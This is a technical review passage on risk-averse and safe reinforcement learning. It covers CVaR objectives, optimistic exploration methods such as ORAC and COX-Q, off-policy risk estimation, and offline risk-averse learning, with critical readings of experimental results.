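*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a 2022 method that moves the risk level from risk-seeking to risk-averse on a schedule, and a 2023 method that randomises the risk level to avoid biased optimism. Ganguly, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Risk‑Seeking Reinforcement Learning via Multi‑Timescale EVaR Optimization*, train a risk-seeking policy to get higher returns. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* instead makes the agent risk-seeking only towards epistemic uncertainty, and proves that this explores efficiently.

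### Which CVaR the agent optimises

CVaR-MDP also has a flaw that more exploration wouldn't fix. Suppose the first half of an episode pays 10 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. In the second half, the agent can take a certain 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. At the 25% level, the worst quarter of episodes are those that paid 0 in the first half. Their average return is 1 with the safe option and 1.5 with the gamble, so the gamble gives the better CVaR for the whole episode. An agent that recalculates the CVaR when it reaches the second half applies the 25% cutoff a second time, gets 0 for the gamble, and takes the safe option.

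Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that this standard way of choosing actions can converge to a policy that is optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole return nor for a CVaR reapplied at each step. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, list Keramati and colleagues' method among those affected. Keramati and colleagues had acknowledged that the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far, which their policy ignores, but they expected the loss to be small in practice. Their algorithm did reach the optimum in the machine-replacement task, the only one where they could calculate it exactly.

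The solution is for the agent to track a *budget*. It picks a target return $b$ at the start, subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives, and tries to minimise the expected shortfall below the target. In the example with a target of 3, an agent that received 0 in the first half still needs 3. The expected shortfall is 2 for the safe option and 1.5 for the gamble, so it gambles.

In the original 2011 version of this approach, the agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode. Muni and colleagues rewrote it so that the agent gets credit at each step for reducing the shortfall. If it still needs 3 and receives 1, it gets credit for 1 immediately. They prove that the new updates converge, and they bound the error from rounding the budget to a grid. A single training run also produces policies for every risk level.

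### What risk aversion costs in data

Work that uses the budget supplied the missing theory on learning speed. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) define regret as the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy played, summed over episodes. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, is optimistic about tail risk, like CVaR-MDP. It underestimates the shortfall by an amount that shrinks with experience, and so overestimates the CVaR.

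They prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which regret after $K$ episodes is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\tau}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\tau$ is the risk level, and returns lie between 0 and 1. For the worst 5%, this is about 4.5 times the regret for the average. The reason is that small differences in rare outcomes are hard to detect but have a large effect on CVaR. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.96, and both otherwise pay 0. Their averages differ by 0.01, but their CVaRs at the 5% level are 0 and 0.2. It would take about 3,400 draws of each before the difference between them was twice its standard error.

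The shift in CVaR-MDP probably makes this harder than necessary. It is the same size however small the tail is, although small probabilities can be estimated more precisely than large ones. After 100 draws with $c = 0.5$, the shift is 0.05, while the standard error of an observed 1% frequency is 0.01. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier bandit algorithm that uses the same inequality has regret that grows with $1/\tau$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, though that algorithm may work better in practice when $\tau$ isn't close to 0.

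CVaR-UCBVI had been proved to match the lower bound only when returns vary continuously, which excludes tasks that either succeed or fail. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed this condition without changing the algorithm. The agent picks the target $b$ that maximises $b$ minus the estimated shortfall divided by $\tau$. A target of 0 always scores 0, so the chosen target scores at least 0 and its estimated shortfall can't exceed $\tau$. This also limits how much the shortfall can vary, as the proof requires.

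Low CVaR regret does not guarantee safe exploration, although Wang and colleagues say it does, because regret is a total over all episodes and a low total still allows very bad episodes early on. Chen's full bound has large constants. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a 5% risk level and a 5% chance of error, it exceeds the number of episodes, and is therefore uninformative, until the agent has completed about eight trillion of them. Both results assume that the agent knows the rewards in advance and only has to learn how its actions change the state.

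*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the learning process itself. It measures ordinary regret, based on average reward, in the worst share of learning runs. An optimistic algorithm with no aversion to risk comes close to the best possible result when the number of states is small and fixed. The paper's lower bound on regret rises by about 41% between the worst 5% of runs and the worst 1%, once there are enough episodes. The same change in the risk level of the policy's own returns raises the lower bound of Wang and colleagues by about 124%. Guarding against an unlucky learning run therefore adds much less regret than guarding against an unlucky episode, at least when the only harm is lost reward.

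## ORAC and COX-Q: a separate exploring policy around a risk-averse one

CVaR-MDP trains on optimistic estimates, so its final policy can be too optimistic as well. Other methods keep the estimates cautious and use optimism only to pick the actions that gather data. The idea came from ordinary reinforcement learning, where there is no safety limit and the cautious estimates are of reward.

### Moving the mean of the exploration policy

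Robots usually need continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains Recovery RL's task policy, samples these actions from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state. It trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because an agent that maximises noisy estimates tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high.

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* that this caution slows exploration. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the policy narrows around it and stops sampling the actions that would reveal the mistake. They call this "pessimistic underexploration". The agent also samples actions from a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so it tries both sides of the mean equally often, even though its recent policies have probably covered one side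 already.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), trains a target policy on a pessimistic value estimate and collects data with a separate exploration policy. Suppose the two critics estimate an action's value at 10 and 6, so the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. The lower estimate is 6, and the upper estimate, which adds 4.66 standard deviations to the mean, is 17.3. If both critics estimate another action's value at 9, its lower and upper estimates are both 9. The target policy therefore prefers this second action, while the exploration policy prefers the first, on which the critics disagree.

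OAC doesn't search all possible actions for the highest upper estimate. It calculates the slope $g$ of the upper estimate at the target policy's mean $\mu_T$, and moves the mean uphill:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma_T\, g}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of the target policy, which the exploration policy shares. The parameter $\delta$ caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much they differ. If the action is a single number, the shift is $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations of the target policy, no matter how steep the slope is.

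Automatic tuning set $\sqrt{2\delta}$ to 6.86. A normally distributed policy would practically never take an action 6.86 standard deviations from its mean, although Ciosek and colleagues describe the two policies as close. The cap on the shift scales with the target policy's spread, so if that policy has already narrowed around a false peak, the shift shrinks too. This probably weakens the remedy where the agent needs it most.

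On a simulated humanoid robot, OAC reached a return of 5,033 ± 147, compared with 4,586 ± 117 for SAC. Of four other robots, it did somewhat better than SAC on one and about the same on another, and results on a third varied too much between runs to compare. Ciosek and colleagues also tested a version that shifted the mean to raise the lower estimate instead of the upper one. It performed worse than OAC on the humanoid but only slightly worse or equally well elsewhere, so much of the benefit outside the hardest task may come from the shift rather than the optimism.

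### Training two separate actors

In *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, Nauman and Cygan (2025) train a second neural network for exploration instead of calculating a shift at each step. A pessimistic actor maximises a lower bound on reward and supplies the critics' training targets, while an optimistic actor maximises an upper bound and collects the data. A penalty limits the KL divergence between the two actors, and the algorithm (DAC) adjusts both the penalty and the degree of optimism to keep the divergence near a target value.

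In an earlier version, *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), they also show that optimism and pessimism can share a formula. For an uncertain value $V$,

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{2\beta V}\big] \approx \text{mean}(V) + \beta\,\text{variance}(V).$$

A positive $\beta$ gives O'Donoghue's optimistic score and a negative one a pessimistic score. If two critics output 6 and 10, the score is about 8.4 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 7.6 for $\beta = -0.1$. The algorithm uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the theory only approximates it.

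Across 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, DAC matched the final performance of the best comparable method in 60% as many steps. It needed about 15% more computing time than SAC. Nauman and Cygan also tested the method with parts removed on 15 tasks. An agent that used the optimistic actor for everything scored 8% as much as the full method, or 17% with heavier training on each step of data. Removing the KL penalty cut the score to 42%, or 77% with heavier training. They suggest that the penalty helps because a learner does badly when its data come from a policy very unlike its own.

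These results support using two policies, but they don't concern safety. The pessimism in OAC and DAC keeps the agent from overestimating reward, and neither algorithm represents harm.

### How ORAC adds a limit on cost

McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic) extends OAC's shift to constrained problems. Its target policy comes from Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in *WCSAC* (2021) to limit the CVaR of cost instead of the average. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) developed WCSAC further with the type of critic that ORAC uses, which predicts the range of total costs that could follow an action. WCSAC maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the CVaR of cost, and raises $\lambda$ whenever the CVaR exceeds the limit.

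ORAC leaves this learning process alone and changes only how the agent acts while it gathers data. At every step it does the following:

1. It calculates an upper bound on reward from two critics, as OAC does, by adding three or four standard deviations to their mean.
2. It calculates a lower bound on the CVaR of cost. Several cost critics each predict 32 quantiles of the cost distribution. For each quantile, ORAC takes the critics' mean and subtracts one or two standard deviations. It then averages the quantiles in the bad tail.
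3. It adjusts the weight on cost to $\bar\lambda = \lambda - (\text{limit} - \text{lower bound})$, or to 0 if this is negative.
4. It moves the target policy's mean in the direction that most increases the upper bound on reward minus $\bar\lambda$ times the lower bound on cost, and draws an action around the new mean.

The shift starts at 4 standard deviations of the target policy and falls steadily to 0 by the end of training. If the action is a single number, about one in 32,000 samples from the target policy would be at least 4 standard deviations from its mean in a given direction.

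In step 2, ORAC treats risk in the opposite way from the conservative critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Suppose the cost limit is 5, and one critic predicts a cost of 8 for every outcome in the tail while the other predicts 20. Their mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 6, so subtracting two standard deviations gives 2. The exploration policy therefore treats the action as within the limit, although both critics predict that it exceeds it. If $\lambda$ is 0, as it is at the start of training in the maze below, the adjusted weight is also 0 and the agent ignores cost. Once the agent has seen enough bad outcomes that both critics predict 20, the weight rises to 15.

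The adjustment in step 3 subtracts an amount of cost from a weight, so its effect depends on the units of cost. If the same cost were measured in hundredths, the gap between 2 and 5 would grow from 3 to 300 and could far exceed $\lambda$. The method probably needs retuning whenever the scale of the cost changes.

### The guarded maze

McCarthy and colleagues used a constrained version of the maze that Greenberg and colleagues used to test whether optimism prevents stagnation. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a zone with a safety cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the agent can't see beforehand whether there is a guard. The long path always has a safety cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and WCSAC and ORAC apply it to the worst 5% of episodes.

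| | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Short path, average cost | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Short path, average of the worst 5% | 20 | 20 |
| Long path, cost | 4 | 4 |
| WCSAC runs that found the long path | 60% | 30% |
| ORAC runs that found the long path | 100% | 80% |
| WCSAC, average steps to find it | 308,000 | 425,000 |
| ORAC, average steps to find it | 230,000 | 263,000 |

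A risk-neutral learner took the short path every time, which is correct for an agent that only has to keep its average cost below 5. For the other two learners, only the long path reaches the goal within the limit. WCSAC often got stuck and took neither path, and McCarthy and colleagues suspect that its critics overestimated the cost of the long path.

Each percentage comes from ten runs. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one at 15% would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and one as large as the gap at 10% about 7% of the time. The combined gap is harder to attribute to chance, since ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9.

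ORAC clearly gets stuck less often than WCSAC, but the evidence that it learns faster is weaker, because the averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps, the full length of training. Without the failed runs, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps and ORAC about 230,000 at the 15% setting. At the 10% setting, WCSAC needed about 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000.

The maze also gives an extra reward of 1 in the upper right corner to encourage agents to take the long path, because agents in early experiments got stuck there and didn't explore that path enough. WCSAC still failed in 11 of 20 runs, which makes its stagnation look worse. But the result doesn't establish that ORAC would find the long path without the extra reward.

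McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC aims for a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. They report which path each agent learned to take, but not how many times it met the guard during training.

### Larger tasks

The researchers also trained the agents for 5 million steps on two simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, a robot has to reach a goal without touching fixed obstacles. In PointButton1, it has to press the right button while some of the obstacles move. The limit on the CVaR of cost was 10 per episode. The table shows results for the trained policies over ten seeds.

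| Task and share of worst episodes | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR of cost, WCSAC | CVaR of cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst 50% | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, worst 25% | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, worst 50% | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, worst 25% | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

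Every difference between the two methods is smaller than either method's spread. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's reward in the last row significantly higher, but the gap of 1.1 is less than one standard error with ten seeds. ORAC also exceeded the limit by more than WCSAC did in that row. Its best result is in the third row, where it met a limit that WCSAC exceeded.

That case depends on the settings. McCarthy and colleagues varied the degree of optimism about reward and about cost, and the number of cost critics, on the same task and risk level. Counting the main experiment, ORAC met the limit of 10 in two of eight configurations, and its CVaR in the others ranged from 10.3 to 14.6. Every configuration except the main experiment had only four seeds, so some of this variation is noise. Tuning can also help ORAC. At the 25% level, with eight cost critics instead of five, it lowered the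 CVaR to 8.2 and earned nearly twice WCSAC's reward.

The strongest result outside the maze comes from CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent manages a building's heating, cooling and battery to keep the indoor temperature comfortable and reduce demand on the electricity grid. Random power cuts are the rare bad events. ORAC's reward was −1,299 ± 57 and WCSAC's was −1,418 ± 119, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Both met the limit of 720 on the worst 5% of months, with CVaRs of 703 and 700. During power cuts, ORAC also left the building outside the comfortable range about 7% less of the time.

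ORAC closed only about 15% of the reward gap between WCSAC and a risk-neutral learner, which earned −606 but broke the limit with a CVaR of 861. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because any policy that meets the limit has to use energy to maintain comfort and prepare for power cuts.

### How COX-Q limits the cost of exploring

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies the cost limit to data collection as well as deployment. Its algorithm, COX-Q, keeps the upper bound on reward and the lower bound on cost, and adds rules for the direction and length of the shift.

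The direction of the shift depends on whether the critics' mean estimate of cost is within the limit. If it is, the agent moves towards higher reward. (The pseudocode keeps the cost term here, although the paper's text says only reward counts.) If the estimate is over the limit, COX-Q requires a shift that neither raises the estimated cost nor lowers the estimated reward.

Suppose a car's action consists of acceleration and steering, with equal spread in both. The estimated reward rises by 3 per unit of acceleration and by 1 per unit of steering. The estimated cost rises by 1 per unit of acceleration and doesn't depend on steering. With a cost weight of 1, the combined direction is $(3,1) - (1,0) = (2,1)$. The car would speed up even though it is already over its cost limit, because the reward outweighs the cost. COX-Q removes the part of the shift that raises the cost, which leaves $(0,1)$.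 The car then tries different steering with the same acceleration, which raises the estimated reward without changing the estimated cost.

ORAC would raise the weight on cost in this situation, which might be enough to stop the car from accelerating. COX-Q's rule works with any weight, as long as the estimates are right.

COX-Q then sets the size of the shift. If the limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8, and the full shift would add 5, it takes 40% of the shift, which uses up the remaining 2. If the cost is already over the limit, it makes the full shift when the direction lowers the mean cost estimate and no shift when the direction raises it.

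A slower adjustment changes the maximum shift during training. Li and colleagues intend this maximum to shrink when the average cost of recent data exceeds the limit and to grow when the cost is below it. Minimising the formula in the paper does the opposite, but the training results match the intention, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

### Correcting the estimate of cost

All these rules depend on the cost critics, which tend to underestimate cost in off-policy training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that off-policy methods do so significantly and then exceed their cost limits. The policy favours actions whose cost the critics underestimate, just as in SAC it favours actions whose reward they overestimate.

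COX-Q corrects for this with *truncated quantile critics*. It pools the quantiles that five cost critics predict and discards some of the lowest before averaging. For example, the average of 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12 is 4, but without the two lowest values it is 6. For reward, the method discards the highest values instead. Choosing how many values to discard gives finer control than taking the lower or higher of two estimates.

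### What COX-Q cost in training and in deployment

Li and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of simulated task and recorded the cost of collecting data separately from the cost of the trained policy.

In the first kind, four robots must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. COX-Q's test costs quickly fell to nearly zero, and its training costs stayed near or below the cost limit, particularly from mid-training onwards. Every competing off-policy method had higher training costs on at least one robot. On the humanoid, none of the competing methods learned to walk fast enough to break the speed limit, so their near-zero costs don't show that they are safe. Li and colleagues give the cost limit as 5 per episode in the main text and 25 in the appendix, so the size of the margin is unclear.

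On these tasks, variants with the truncated critics earned more reward than the competing methods whether or not they explored optimistically, so the critics account for most of the extra reward. Both ORAC-style and COX-Q-style optimistic exploration increased the training cost, but COX-Q's rules kept the increase within the limit.

In the navigation tasks, robots had to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object past hazards, with a cost limit of 10. COX-Q's training and test costs exceeded the limit early on because the critics underestimated the cost, but both ended up below it. The choice of exploration policy made little difference. The direction that raised reward conflicted with the one that lowered cost in fewer than 10% of early steps, so COX-Q and ORAC usually moved the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs is underestimating the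 cost, not how the agent explores.

The driving tasks are the most demanding, because the other vehicles react to the car. The car has to overtake on a highway, turn left across an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. Any collision, departure from the road or serious traffic violation has a cost of 10. When the researchers set a lower cost for leaving the road than for colliding, the car learned to drive off the road. The table shows the number of collisions and departures from the road during training (512,000 steps, leaving out the first 5,120) and in 2,000 test drives afterwards. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

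| Scenario | Measure | SAC with a cost weight | CAL | ORAC-style | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events, training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Unsafe events, test | 196 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| | Timeouts, test | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events, training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Unsafe events, test | 35 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| | Timeouts, test | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
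| T-junction | Unsafe events, training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Unsafe events, test | 57 | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| | Timeouts, test | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events in training than the ORAC-style version, which used the same critics. COX-Q was also as safe or safer in testing and rarely ran out of time. The ORAC-style policy failed to finish 44% of its overtaking drives, so optimistic exploration didn't prevent it from stagnating.

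CAL, the cautious method of Wu, Tang and colleagues, has no optimistic exploration policy and had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios. COX-Q had 7% more at the T-junction, 8% more in overtaking and 52% more at the intersection, but fewer accidents after training. At the intersection, it had 384 more unsafe events in training and 10 fewer accidents per 2,000 test drives. If the training accidents were real, COX-Q's trained policy would have to make about 77,000 crossings to prevent as many accidents as the extra exploration caused. For overtaking, the figure is about 2,700 drives. Whether the extra exploration is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the trained policy will be used and whether training takes place in simulation. Each method had only one training run, so small differences, such as 14 accidents against 24, could be due to chance.

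None of the methods came close to the stated limit, an average cost of 0.01 per episode, which allows one accident in 1,000 drives. COX-Q had 7 per 1,000 at the intersection and 52 when overtaking. Li and colleagues chose a limit this low so that the agent would stay over it during training and COX-Q's rules would apply almost constantly. They also turned off the slow adjustment of the maximum shift, which would have reduced exploration to zero. Under these conditions, COX-Q can shift its actions only in directions that lower the mean estimate of cost, so in driving its exploration policy was optimistic only in choosing among actions that seemed safer than the target policy's.

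Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't control the cost of exploration while the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training. They also warn that training every critic on the same pooled quantiles may make the critics too similar. The critics would then agree even about unfamiliar actions, and the method would underestimate its uncertainty. Another difficulty, in both ORAC and COX-Q, is that the critics have to learn about the target policy's worst outcomes from data that a bolder policy collected.

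## Estimating a cautious policy's worst outcomes from a bold policy's data

An optimistic explorer spends much of its time in states the cautious policy will rarely visit, so its data can include thousands of bad outcomes and still provide little information about those the cautious policy will encounter after deployment.

### Finishing the two-option example

Worst outcomes are easiest to estimate for a single option that the explorer has tried many times. In the two-option example, A always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 3 or occasionally 0. A cautious learner should switch to B only when a lower bound on B's CVaR at the 25% level exceeds 1.

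Suppose the explorer has drawn B 120 times and received six zeros. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which CVaR-MDP uses to be optimistic, also works in the pessimistic direction. With 95% confidence, the observed share of outcomes at or below any payoff is too low by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 120}} = 0.112.$$

The learner therefore moves 0.112 of the probability to the worst possible payoff, which raises the share of zeros from 5% to 16.2%. The worst 25% of outcomes is now made up of the 16.2% that are zeros and 8.8% that are threes, so its average is $0.088 \times 3 / 0.25 = 1.06$. This is far below B's true CVaR of 2.4 but above 1, so the cautious policy can adopt B.

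The inequality covers the whole distribution, but this decision only requires a bound on the chance of a payoff below 3. After two zeros in 40 draws, an exact binomial calculation puts that chance at no more than 14.9%, so B's CVaR is at least 1.21. Both bounds assume a number of draws fixed in advance. A learner that checks after every draw and switches at the first success needs a stricter bound.

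### When the explorer rarely acts like the cautious policy

The data on B were easy to use because the cautious policy would get the same payoffs from B as the explorer did. The problem is harder when the explorer mostly does something else. Suppose that every episode has one step, and that the explorer picks a cautious action A in 10% of episodes while the execution policy will pick it in 90%. Importance weighting counts each A episode 9 times and each of the others 0.11 times. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of episodes that the execution policy would have to run itself to give an equally precise estimate:

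$$\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{1000}{0.1 \times 9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.11^2} \approx 123.$$

Even 123 episodes may be too few to reveal a rare disaster. If A causes a disaster in one of every 200 episodes, the chance that none occurs in the 100 episodes that contain A is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. The weighted estimate of the risk from A is then zero, while the true risk for the execution policy is 0.45%. If one disaster does occur, it counts nine times and the estimate becomes 0.9%, twice the true figure. The explorer would need about 6,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster from A. Accidents may be common in the other 90% of its episodes, but they result from an action that the execution policy seldom takes.

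### Off-policy risk assessment

The best-known general method for this problem comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner sees some information, such as a patient's test results, before it chooses an action. Their method, OPRA, estimates the whole distribution of rewards under the execution policy and then calculates any risk measure from it. For $n$ records with rewards $r_i$ and importance weights $w_i$, the estimated probability of a reward of at most $t$ is

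$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{r_i \le t\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights can push the sum above 1, so OPRA cuts it off there.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error at any $t$ is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4\,w_{max}\ln(4/\delta)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

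If rewards lie between 0 and $D$, the error in the CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$ is then at most $\varepsilon D/\alpha$. The same $\varepsilon$ applies to the mean, the variance and the CVaR at every level simultaneously, so an engineer can examine any number of risk measures without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee covers one policy at a time, so comparing many candidates on the same records still creates the multiple-comparisons problem that high-confidence policy improvement avoids by testing only one.

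For the 1,000 episodes above and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.69, which is too large to be useful for judging a tail. Estimating the CVaR of the worst 5% to within a tenth of the reward range requires $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which takes about 11 million episodes. If the execution policy had gathered the data itself, the ordinary DKW inequality would require about 74,000. About a factor of eight of the increase comes from the weights, and the rest from looser constants in the bound.

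A model of the rewards can make the estimate depend less on the weights. OPRA's *doubly robust* version starts from the model's predicted distribution and uses the weighted data only to correct the model's errors. If the model is accurate, the large weights multiply small corrections.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on two classification datasets that they turned into bandit problems, where each action is a choice of label. The policy that gathered the data followed the target policy 10% of the time and chose at random otherwise. On one dataset, the doubly robust version needed about a tenth as much data as plain weighting to reach the same error. On the other, the model was poor at first, and the doubly robust version did worse until there were more than about 1,000 records. The only CVaR in the main results covers the worst half of outcomes, so these experiments don't show how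 well the method handles rare disasters.

The estimate also depends on whether the estimator adds up the weights of the disasters or of the harmless episodes. If the explorer happens to pick A in 90 of the 1,000 episodes instead of 100, and nothing goes wrong, the weights of the harmless episodes add up to only 91% of the total. Subtracting this from 100% gives a disaster rate of 9%, although there were no disasters. Adding up the weights of the disasters directly gives 0. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) proves, in a simplified model with rarely taken actions, that the number of times the explorer took each action, together with the number of outcomes on one side of the threshold, contains all the information in the data about the tail. A method that uses only the second number can't distinguish a missing episode from a disaster.

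*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the distribution of outcomes for each candidate policy and selects the one with the best conservative estimate of risk. Its bounds on risk remain valid even if the data don't include some of the actions a candidate would take.

### Longer episodes

When an episode has several steps, the weights for each step multiply. If the explorer and the execution policy choose A with the same probabilities as before at each of five steps, the largest weight is $9^5 = 59{,}049$. The execution policy chooses A at every step in 59% of episodes, but the explorer does so in only one in 100,000. The average squared weight is about 35,000, so 1,000 episodes from the explorer have an effective sample size of about 0.03 episodes from the execution policy.

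Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, show that a better formula can't solve this in general. For any estimator, there is a problem on which the error in CVaR is at least of order

$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{n}},$$

once $n$ is large enough. Better results need additional information, and their doubly robust estimator for multi-step problems gets it from a learned model of the environment. They tested it on a grid with a slippery cliff and on a diabetes simulator, both with 200 steps per episode, and it was more accurate than every estimator that relied on weights alone. With very little data, the model by itself was sometimes better still. But a learned model has the same gap as the data. If the records contain no disaster after action A, the model will probably predict none.

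Letting the cautious policy collect some of the data limits this problem. If it runs one episode in ten, any sequence of events appears in the combined data at least a tenth as often as it would under the cautious policy alone. No weight can then exceed 10, however long the episode is, and 1,000 episodes are equivalent to at least 100 from the cautious policy. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested such mixtures, and most of its methods became more accurate as the policy being evaluated supplied a larger share of the data. The precaution works less well during learning, because the cautious policy keeps changing and its earlier episodes come from older versions.

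The gap in coverage matters far more for the worst outcomes than for the average. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by the probability that the policy reaches a poorly covered situation, plus a term for the model's error elsewhere. If that probability is 0.5%, the gap can change the average by at most 0.5% of the range of returns. But half of the worst 1% of episodes could reach such situations, so the same gap can change their average by half the range. According to the paper, this probability depends on the true environment and cannot always be estimated from the data.

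Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train neural networks to predict the quantiles of the return. They prove that estimating the full distribution this way takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the average. Even so, *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the estimates are least certain in the tails, because the uncertainty of an estimated quantile depends on the number of samples and on how densely returns cluster around it.

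### Learning a cautious policy from fixed data

The methods so far assess an existing policy, whereas offline reinforcement learning trains a new one from recorded data. A risk-averse learner can use it to turn an explorer's records into an execution policy without taking further risks. The learner has to be pessimistic about actions that rarely appear in the records, because it can't test them.

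*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC, the first risk-averse method of this kind. One network proposes an action by imitating the recorded behaviour, which keeps the policy close to actions in the data. A second network changes the proposed action by a limited amount to increase the CVaR that a distributional critic predicts.

The experiments tested O-RAAC on three simulated robots. The data came from moderately skilled policies, and each step in which a robot moved too fast or leaned too far had a 10% chance of a large penalty. The table gives the average return of the worst 10% of episodes.

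| Robot | Policy that gathered the data | O-RAAC | O-RAAC without imitation | Risk-neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 214 | −55 | 66 |
| Walker2D | −56 | 751 | 55 | 31 |
| Hopper | 674 | 1,416 | 71 | 1,008 |

Risk aversion without imitation did worse than the original policy on two of the robots. On the third it did slightly better but still failed badly. On another dataset, the risk-neutral version of the method moved Hopper away from the risky lean but overshot to the opposite side, where there was too little data for accurate estimates.

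Imitation is less suitable when the data come from a bold explorer, because it pulls the cautious policy towards bold actions. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, drop the imitation and make the critic pessimistic. Their method, CODAC, lowers every quantile of an action's predicted return by

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu(a|s)-D(a|s)}{D(a|s)},$$

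where $\mu$ is the learner's current policy, $D(a|s)$ is the action's share of the records in that state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same ratio that raises the estimated danger in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic.

With the earlier proportions and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update lowers A's quantiles by 0.4 and raises those of the action the explorer took most often by 0.04. The penalty falls most heavily on A, the cautious action, because the explorer rarely took it. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can therefore conflict with risk aversion, and may push the execution policy back towards the behaviour that risk aversion was meant to rule out.

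Whether this happens depends on how varied the data are. Ma and colleagues trained on everything a risk-neutral agent recorded while learning, including its poor early attempts. A simulated point or a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, and the direct route crossed a region with a small chance of a high cost. The table shows the results of 100 test episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Policy | Point: return, worst 10% | Point: steps in risky region | Ant: return, worst 10% | Ant: steps in risky region |
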